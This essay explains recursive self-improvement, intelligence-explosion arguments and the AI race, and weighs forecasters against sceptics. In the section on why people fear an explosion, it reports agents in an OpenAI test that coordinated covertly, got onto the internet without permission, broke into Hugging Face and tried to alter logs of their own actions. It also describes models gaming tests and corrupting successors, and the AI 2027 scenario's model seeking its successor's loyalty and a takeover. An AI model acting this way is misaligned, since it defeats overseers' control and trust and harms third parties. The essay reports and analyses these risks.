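# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the race to build it first

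## What self-improving AI and the AI race mean

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. If the loop ever makes AI progress speed up by itself, far beyond its earlier rate, the result is an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965. The supposed end point of the explosion is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

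For decades, recursive self-improvement was only an idea. That changed as frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable models of their time, began to hand parts of their research to the models. Anjaly Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, rated about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026 as work that Claude leads under human supervision. The developers are rivals, and so are some of the governments behind them, which leads people to hope or fear that whoever gets self-improvement going first will stay ahead permanently.

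### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different network design or a more efficient way to do the arithmetic. Researchers try these on small models first, because a full-sized training run costs too much to risk on an untested change. They use the changes that work in pretraining, where an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the patterns that led to high scores. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) describes the kind of reinforcement learning behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics, in which a program checks each answer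 so that no person has to grade it. Developers then evaluate the model for ability and danger, and use what they find to develop the next round of ideas.

Real laboratories are less orderly. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into more than sixty tasks in six groups, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Epoch AI decided against sorting the tasks by stage of training, partly because some, such as writing experiment code, occur at every stage. It also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. At 2, the AI assists a person who directs the work; at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction; at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the output; at 5, there is little or no human involvement. Anthropic's "leads" is a 4 on this scale, though Epoch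 AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective.

Models now play some part in every step, but their contribution is very uneven. They are weakest at the start. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agents (models that work through a task with tools, step by step) rarely did high-level planning in the first eight months of 2026, though researchers increasingly used them for coding and experiments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar gap: Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but falls well short of them in choosing what to aim for. On large training runs, agents help to find faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two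 hours it isolated a single debugging flag as the cause. The company estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. In the reinforcement learning stage, models can produce their own practice material and grade their own answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that this works where a checker exists, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. Models also act as judges in evaluation, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products.

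### Four meanings of "self-improvement"

In the weakest sense of recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI is a tool that writes some of the code while a researcher decides what to do. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Some would already call this RSI. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

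Directed research requires more of the AI, which runs the project after a person picks the question and the measure of success. In an Anthropic experiment of April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared results with each other, and they beat two human researchers by a wide margin on the chosen score. However, humans had selected the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. OpenAI's "research intern" is also meant for directed research. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

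Anthropic reserves the term RSI for something much stronger, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Nobody has demonstrated such a system. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, states that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Even a system with this autonomy would still need people, if only to run the power stations, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who claims such autonomy should specify how much people are involved and where.

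The popular image, by contrast, is of a single program that rewrites its own code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to the "seed AI" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who meant a system whose changes to itself increase its ability to make further changes, beyond any gain on the task at hand. Small versions exist in agents that edit their own harness, which is the instructions, tools and control code around a model, though the network inside can stay unchanged. But thousands of agents, a few hundred people and a stock of automated tests could together improve AI recursively without any one program modifying itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself.

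Much public confusion comes from mixing up these meanings. When a company reports that AI writes most of its code, it is describing tools and research that people direct, but readers picture an AI building its own successor. Most published work covers the more modest kinds of self-improvement. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed describe improving a system against a fixed outside standard, with humans auditing the outcome, though the survey could only cover what laboratories choose to publish.

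A feedback loop in which AI improves AI does not necessarily amplify itself. Each generation may help with the next and still add less than the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold for an intelligence explosion at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability yields enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

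### Software, chips and money

Improvement can travel round the loop by three routes, and they differ in speed and in how many people they need.

The software route is the shortest. AI finds a better algorithm, developers use it to train the next model, and that model looks for the next algorithm, all on the chips already installed. Ord mentions AI-found methods for training networks and for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. A software improvement can make the next model smarter, or reduce the computing power needed to run it so that the same chips can run more copies in parallel. Many recent mathematical models include only the second effect, and Ord remarks that they really describe a "labour explosion".

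Better AI can also design better chips and better ways to manufacture them, which increases the amount of computation available. But a factory has to make the chips and someone has to install and power them, so each round of hardware improvement takes far longer than a change of code.

The investment loop doesn't require AI to do research. Better models earn more, and the earnings pay for more chips, which train better models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast from 2025, calculated that if current trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and use 1,000 times as much computation as the largest models at the time. Such spending could make sense if AI came to automate significant tasks across the economy. AI companies' revenue was tripling every year, and at that rate it would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The speed of this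 loop depends on customers and investors. When people speak of an explosion within months, they nearly always mean the software loop, because only that loop can run without waiting for construction.

### Training, experiment and effective compute

In AI, "compute" means computation, and three kinds are easy to confuse. Training compute is the amount a developer uses to train a model. Experiment compute is the amount its researchers use to test ideas before and between large training runs. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

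Suppose a developer has 100 units of computation a year and uses 60 for experiments and 40 for one big training run. Through the experiments, it finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result. The next year, its training compute is still 40 units, but its effective compute is 80, because the old method would have needed 80 units to get the same result.

Even if AI takes over the thinking, a developer with 60 units of compute a year can run only 60 experiments that use one unit each. AI might learn more from the same compute by choosing better experiments or finding smaller ones that are just as informative, but ideas alone will not increase the amount of compute. How much this limits the software loop is among the most disputed questions in the subject. OpenAI lists compute as a constraint that could tighten as other obstacles are removed.

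### What kind of race

Firms race for customers, staff and investors, while states race for military strength, wealth and independence from foreign suppliers. A government can impose the same limit on every firm in its territory, but no authority can do the same to governments, so a limit between states depends on agreement and on verification, meaning ways to check that each party keeps its word. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The two races also intensify each other, since a firm that faces a limit at home can always cite a rival abroad as a reason to oppose it.

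"Race" may also mean no more than hard competition, as in the car market, where the second-best maker still sells cars and may lead next year. A patent race, unlike ordinary competition, has a finishing line, because the first to file can take the exclusive right and a rival who arrives a month later may get nothing for the same work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the leading companies as racing toward systems that can automate AI research. Those systems are a common target, but whether they are also a finishing line depends on what happens to a company that gets there a few months late. A race narrative describes AI development as a contest that one nation or firm will win and the others lose, which assumes that there is a finishing line.

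### From the loop to policy

The argument connecting self-improvement to the AI race is that a strong self-improvement loop makes small leads decisive. This makes it urgent to be first, or to restrict who may build, and that urgency shapes what governments and companies do.

If two developers are three months apart and progress is steady, the leader is ahead by three months of improvement, a gap the rival can tolerate. If RSI then makes the leader's research ten times as fast, the leader makes as much progress in three months as it previously would have in thirty. The rival faces a far more capable opponent during those months, even if its own RSI is about to start. Ord expects RSI to widen gaps in this way and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the extreme case, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

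Salvaggio rejects the premise of a strong loop. He argues that automatic grading trains models for problems that a program can grade, and that skill at those problems does not imply the other abilities exponential self-improvement would require. Many AI researchers also reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views*. Even if the loop is strong, a lead may not be decisive. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production. The company does not use this to argue against the idea of a race, but it does suggest that a laboratory could hold a large technical lead for some time before it could dominate anyone.

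Others accept that leads may become decisive but don't see this as a reason to race. Ord counts the winner-take-all danger among the reasons not to pursue RSI. The restrictions he considers would apply to everyone, and include limits on monthly capability gains, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are getting close to full autonomy and told the Associated Press that pursuing it is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

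The last link, from urgency to policy, can fail even among people who feel the urgency. Anthropic worries that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, yet says it expects it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Instead of relying on the chain, Sarma and colleagues look for measures that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories. The last link can also hold when the first one fails, because governments act on what they believe about the loop. A government convinced that the winner takes all will race whether or not the loop is strong.

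## The argument that AI research by AI leads to an intelligence explosion

People argued for a strong loop long before anyone could test it. Most of I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is about how the brain works and how a machine might imitate it. The argument that made the paper famous takes up a few lines near the beginning. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

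1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine improves on the last by enough to keep the series going.
5. Therefore there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

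Good never wrote down step 4. The steps before it show only that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or whether the next improvement would be harder to find. If the machines become twice as good at design while the remaining design problems become three times as hard, progress slows down. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and much of the later debate is about whether his certainty was justified.

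Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks right so far. His guess that it would probably exist by 2000 was wrong. He believed that human survival depended on building one early, but he also raised the main fear about such machines, that people might not be able to control them. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

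### Chalmers and Yudkowsky on returns

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), split the argument into stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way. After Chalmers gave the argument as a talk, a listener complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that he refused to explain the three terms.

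Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The step to AI+ depends on whether people build the first AI with a method they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce superhuman children. A learning algorithm that improves with more data and computation is far easier to extend.

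The step to AI++ relies on the premise that Good left out. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after 50 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, even though every generation improves on the one before.

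Chalmers discusses what could prevent an intelligence explosion. There might be a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, humans might not be clever enough to start the series, or returns might diminish as in the second example. A system might get better at designing AI without improving at anything else people care about. Systems able to build their successors might also never do it, because they lack the motivation, someone stops them, or a disaster or shortage of resources prevents it.

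Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later stage, and Prinz (2013) concluded that no one then alive should expect to see AI++. So a person could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still reject the claim that matters to the race today, that the later stages will take months.

How fast the stages go depends on how much extra thought a system gets back when it invests thought in becoming a better thinker. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to analyze this as an economist would, calling it the return on cognitive reinvestment. The investment can go into more computers, faster ones or better algorithms. Part of his evidence is that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and use a lot of energy, so natural selection would presumably have stopped enlarging them if the returns had fallen off sharply.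 He also doubts that the steady pace of human science counts against an explosion, because scientists have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in better brains.

Natural selection is very different from laboratory research, though, and fossils can't show what ten times as many AI researchers would achieve. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the matter. He wanted each side to write down the return curve it believed in, so that people could check the curves against history.

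### Researchers that a company can copy

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the modern version of the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They suppose that AI can do all the work of AI research while the stock of chips stays the same, and ask whether better software alone could then make progress accelerate. This version of the argument does not require a program that rewrites itself.

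A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the next one has to learn everything again. Once a company has trained an AI model that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night, and the copies may work much faster than people. If one copy discovers a better technique, the company can train the next version of the model to use it, so that every new copy has it. The copies' research can also make the software more efficient, which lets the same chips run more copies.

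Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that this workforce could number about 20 million researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. The estimate divides that by 500,000, roughly the number of tokens models generated on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, which it treats as a researcher's working day. Allowing for a factor of ten error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers, whereas frontier developers now employ thousands.

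The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top human researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may be optimistic. A company that used all this capacity for research would also have none left for its customers. Still, a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers.

A workforce a thousand times as large won't make progress a thousand times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. Chan and colleagues argue that a large increase should still matter, since progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because cutting the workforce to a tenth could be crippling even if making it ten times as large achieved little.

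A stronger argument is that as AI takes over more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the whole process. Feedback loops are common in technology, and better chips have long been used to run better chip-design software. But human engineers still did much of the design work, and they didn't get any faster.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its changing dates

The best-known account of how this could happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that followed events from start to finish.

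The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In 2026 its AI speeds up research on algorithms by about 50 per cent. By March 2027 a new model writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best programmers working at thirty times human speed. But progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and coding is only part of research. By the autumn the next model is better than any human at AI research as a whole, and the company makes about a year's progress every week. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

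Before that happens, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that the model plans to make its successor loyal to it instead of to them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, AI takes over and humanity dies. In the other, the company slows down and fixes the problem, but power passes to a few dozen technology executives and government officials. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by another co-author, calls their rule "technofeudalism".

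The year in the title was Kokotajlo's most likely date for the explosion. His median, the date by which he thought it as likely as not, had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out, and other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI that could do only part of the research. The new medians were May 2031 for coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Comparing them with 2027 exaggerates the change, because 2027 was a most likely year rather than a median.

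The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, after new models handled longer coding tasks than the group had expected. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The dates barely changed in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

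The largest jump came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, though humans could still contribute alongside the AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

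Their main reason was an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They inferred from it that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its past rate, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But in August even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent. A miss that large suggests something is wrong with the model, and they admit they haven't reached a firm conclusion about what it is.

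Several simpler extrapolations roughly agree with the new forecast, giving dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Others who share the group's fears are less sure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that people are treating a possibility as the baseline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google fall well short of the scenario's curve. The forecast dates have moved by years in both directions over a year, and they are a poor guide to whether the underlying argument is sound, because that argument concerns what happens once AI can do the research, whenever that may be.

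### What 22 researchers claimed in September 2026

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious case and give no date for an explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

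The authors claim that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They think this could set off an explosion in which years of progress take months or less. In their judgement, the productivity gains from automation are still too small to set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

Much of the paper is about what could prevent an explosion, and it acknowledges how little is known. Its view of diminishing returns is fairly optimistic, because past estimates imply that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else held it up. But those estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and Ord argues that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach than recent models suggest.

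The evidence on whether limited compute would prevent an intelligence explosion is mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion, but nobody has established whether they have to. Data could also run short in fields such as biology, where AI must wait for slow and costly experiments to learn whether it was right. In AI research, by contrast, it can test a change and see the result quickly. The argument lacks direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress, and training runs alone can take three months or more.

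Their argument is least convincing on tasks that resist automation. The theoretical study they cite found that fast enough automation could overcome this obstacle, but it assumed that AI was automating research on both hardware and software, while their argument covers only software.

The companies hold much of the missing evidence, so the paper recommends that governments obtain it. Developers would report how much of their research AI does, how fast they are progressing, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outside auditors might work inside some companies. Governments would also prepare ways to limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period, to pause particular work in data centres, and to verify that rivals are keeping to an agreement.

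The authors argue that all this has to be ready beforehand, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favourite. They do not call for a pause now, whereas Lifland and colleagues say it is urgent to pause or at least substantially slow frontier development.

### Why the people who expect an explosion fear it

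An intelligence explosion could do a great deal of good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific progress into years or months, perhaps including medical advances that greatly lengthen life. People would benefit only if they kept control of the AI.

One fear is that AI systems that do AI research will pass their faults on to their successors, since each generation helps to train and test the next. Suppose a model has learned to write code that passes tests without working. The tests it writes may reward the same habit in its successor, which will be better at hiding it. A model with aims of its own might do this on purpose, as in *AI 2027*. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development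 of successors.

The risk grows with each generation. If people miss a serious fault in one generation out of twenty, the chance of missing at least one in ten generations is about 40 per cent. Faster progress doesn't change that figure, but it leaves less time to respond. People could notice the damage and return to an earlier model if the ten generations took ten years, but if they all arrived in one year, the next model would be in training before anyone had properly studied the last. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one for self-improvement would put humanity in an extremely bad position.

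Human oversight would also weaken just as people came to need it more. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice problems and eventually lose the skill to fix them. Chan and colleagues use an incident from July 2026 to show how containment can fail. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The incident did not involve a model corrupting its successor, and the case for that danger still depends more on reasoning than on examples.

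Even if AI is obedient, defences could fall behind attacks. AI may design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. Chan and colleagues add that a state might attack or threaten a rival merely because it expects the rival to have an intelligence explosion first.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long expected AI to take off relatively gradually and developers to make it safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects the systems the loop produces to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in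 a conflict". But according to the same article, most people even in this small community think the extreme risks are a few years away. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in the METR report that alarmed so many of them.

The danger would be smaller if AI accelerated safety research as much as everything else, which Chan and colleagues consider possible. People would then have to decide how far to trust safety research done by the systems it is meant to check.

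## The argument that progress stays gradual

People who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion mostly accept that AI already helps to build better AI, but they don't expect this help to compound fast enough to cause runaway progress. Gradual progress in this sense can still be fast. The futurist Ramez Naam, a leading sceptic in 2026, expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. Some of the sceptics' objections, if correct, would rule out an explosion, while others would only delay it or slow its effects outside the laboratory.

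### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, made one of the most sweeping cases for gradual progress in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued from the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, to the conclusion that there is no general intelligence to increase, only skill at particular problems. An octopus has the skills to live as an octopus, for example, while a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He also argued that a mind depends on its surroundings, since a clever child who grows up without human culture never acquires human abilities. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

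The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem is trivial, because it shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems, and the problems people care about aren't random. Yudkowsky made the same point with a coin in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute he founded. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and have seen M heads and N tails. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next flip is heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads in a row that is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3. The rule works for a coin with any bias, whereas always answering "73 per cent" works only for a coin with about that bias. A person is more general still, because a person would also notice if heads and tails alternated. None of this would help if every sequence were equally likely,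 but the real world is full of patterns, so some methods are more general than others in practice, despite the theorem.

Chollet also argued, more persuasively, that if intelligence determined what people could achieve, those with exceptional IQs would solve the great open problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can't infer much about a much larger or faster mind from the differences between them, just as we can't infer whether humans can reach the Moon from the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any human, without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it endlessly on a computer. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and scientific reasoning, though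 he accepted that someone might draw one.

Chollet denied that an intelligence explosion could happen. He argued that civilisation has been improving itself for centuries through books, computers and institutions, yet science has advanced at a roughly constant pace because new bottlenecks keep appearing. He expected better AI to join this process without changing its character. Yudkowsky agreed that science hasn't sped up recently, which he blamed on bureaucracy, but pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially. This reply is weak because exponential growth can be very slow. At 2 per cent a year, a quantity takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

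### Thorstad's objection to the growth claims

That calculation comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) focuses on growth. For the sake of argument, he grants that the idea of general intelligence makes sense and that AI may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that AI will then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such a strong claim needs strong evidence, because fast growth often ends. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model, it reached infinity by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

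Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take more work. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity kept doubling every two years or so, but by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. The difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so Thorstad doesn't expect it to disappear when AI does the research. Any step that AI can't speed up will also limit the speed of the whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instantaneous and the others don't speed up, the process becomes only ten times as fast.

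He also doubts that better hardware brings a proportionate gain in intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a fast intelligence explosion was likely. In his model, the speed of progress equals the effort that goes into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, I, and difficulty stays constant, progress is proportional to I, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom assumed instead that difficulty falls as 1/I. Progress is then proportional to I², and intelligence grows towards infinity in a finite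 time. To justify this assumption, he supposed that computers had doubled in capability every eighteen months on roughly constant effort. But the effort had risen eighteenfold, which suggests that improving computers had become harder.

A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, shows how weak a self-improvement loop could be. Suppose designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, so that the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. After a time T, intelligence would grow to about T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post concludes that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design would differ from chess.

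The usual reply is that AI systems doing research would add to their own workforce. Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns, though estimates of both are very uncertain.

Thorstad's argument is also stronger against endless growth than against a short burst. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Ten years of progress in one year might be enough to upset the balance between rivals, yet it would fall far short of the singularity he attacks. Ord shows that there are also intermediate cases, in which growth is faster than exponential but does not head for infinity. Growth heads for infinity only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero.

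### Many inventors or one system

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that growth comes from many small innovations, which firms make in different places and then trade or copy. He expected AI to develop in the same way. To pull ahead, a single project would have to out-invent the rest of the world, including the rest of the world's AI. Chollet similarly argued that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI could not build something smarter than itself any more than a single human could.

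Yudkowsky replied in the MIRI piece that single systems do sometimes outdo everyone. People had put centuries of effort into chess and Go, and one machine beat them at each. He also described a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who chose their moves together in an online forum with help from four masters. Yudkowsky took this to show that human brains combine badly because speech is slow, and that an AI wouldn't have this problem.

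These examples are less decisive than they look, because both players relied on other people's work. Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, and AlphaGo Zero ran on chips that it had no part in designing. One player can win a game with that kind of support, but it doesn't follow that one system could replace the economy that provides it.

Hanson's objection is more about who would benefit from an explosion than about whether one will happen. He has suggested that the world economy could one day double every month or so. If he is right about how innovation spreads, progress might become extremely fast without leaving any one developer far ahead, and the case for racing would be much weaker. So far, a few companies train models general enough to replace many specialised programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But there is more than one such company, and they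 copy each other, which is closer to Hanson's view.

### The slow business of putting AI to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products, each of which advances at its own pace. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but that is very little evidence that it could practise law.

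Slow adoption can also slow invention. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the paper, explains that developers of a normal technology learn what to fix by watching people use it, so they can't rush ahead of their customers. It compares Waymo's self-driving cars with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Waymo's project was about twenty years old when the commentary appeared, yet its cars still didn't take passengers on freeways or in snow, because each stage needed careful trials on real roads. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within a few hours it was better than any human.

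AI research may be more like chess than driving, since a computer can check much of the work. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* casts doubt on how quickly gains in AI research would spread to other fields, because AI would probably need new methods to learn from far fewer examples.

Adoption may also come in jumps. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that a technology often spreads rapidly through an industry once it becomes worth using, as happened with electrification. An economy that changes slowly on average could still go through a series of sudden upheavals.

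So slow deployment would mainly delay the effects of an explosion. A company could make years of progress inside its own data centres while ordinary life changed little, and Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would still describe the world outside. They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence as "incoherent". If they are right, an explosion couldn't reach the end point usually predicted for it. But slow adoption doesn't establish that claim, which needs an argument more like Chollet's. Their gradual future is also partly a recommendation, since they think people can and should keep AI under control as a tool.

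### Naam on diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to produce runaway growth. He argues that even fully automating AI research wouldn't be enough by itself, because AI systems doing the research would face the same diminishing returns as human researchers. He calls the estimate tentative and admits that he could be underestimating AI, as forecasters have repeatedly done.

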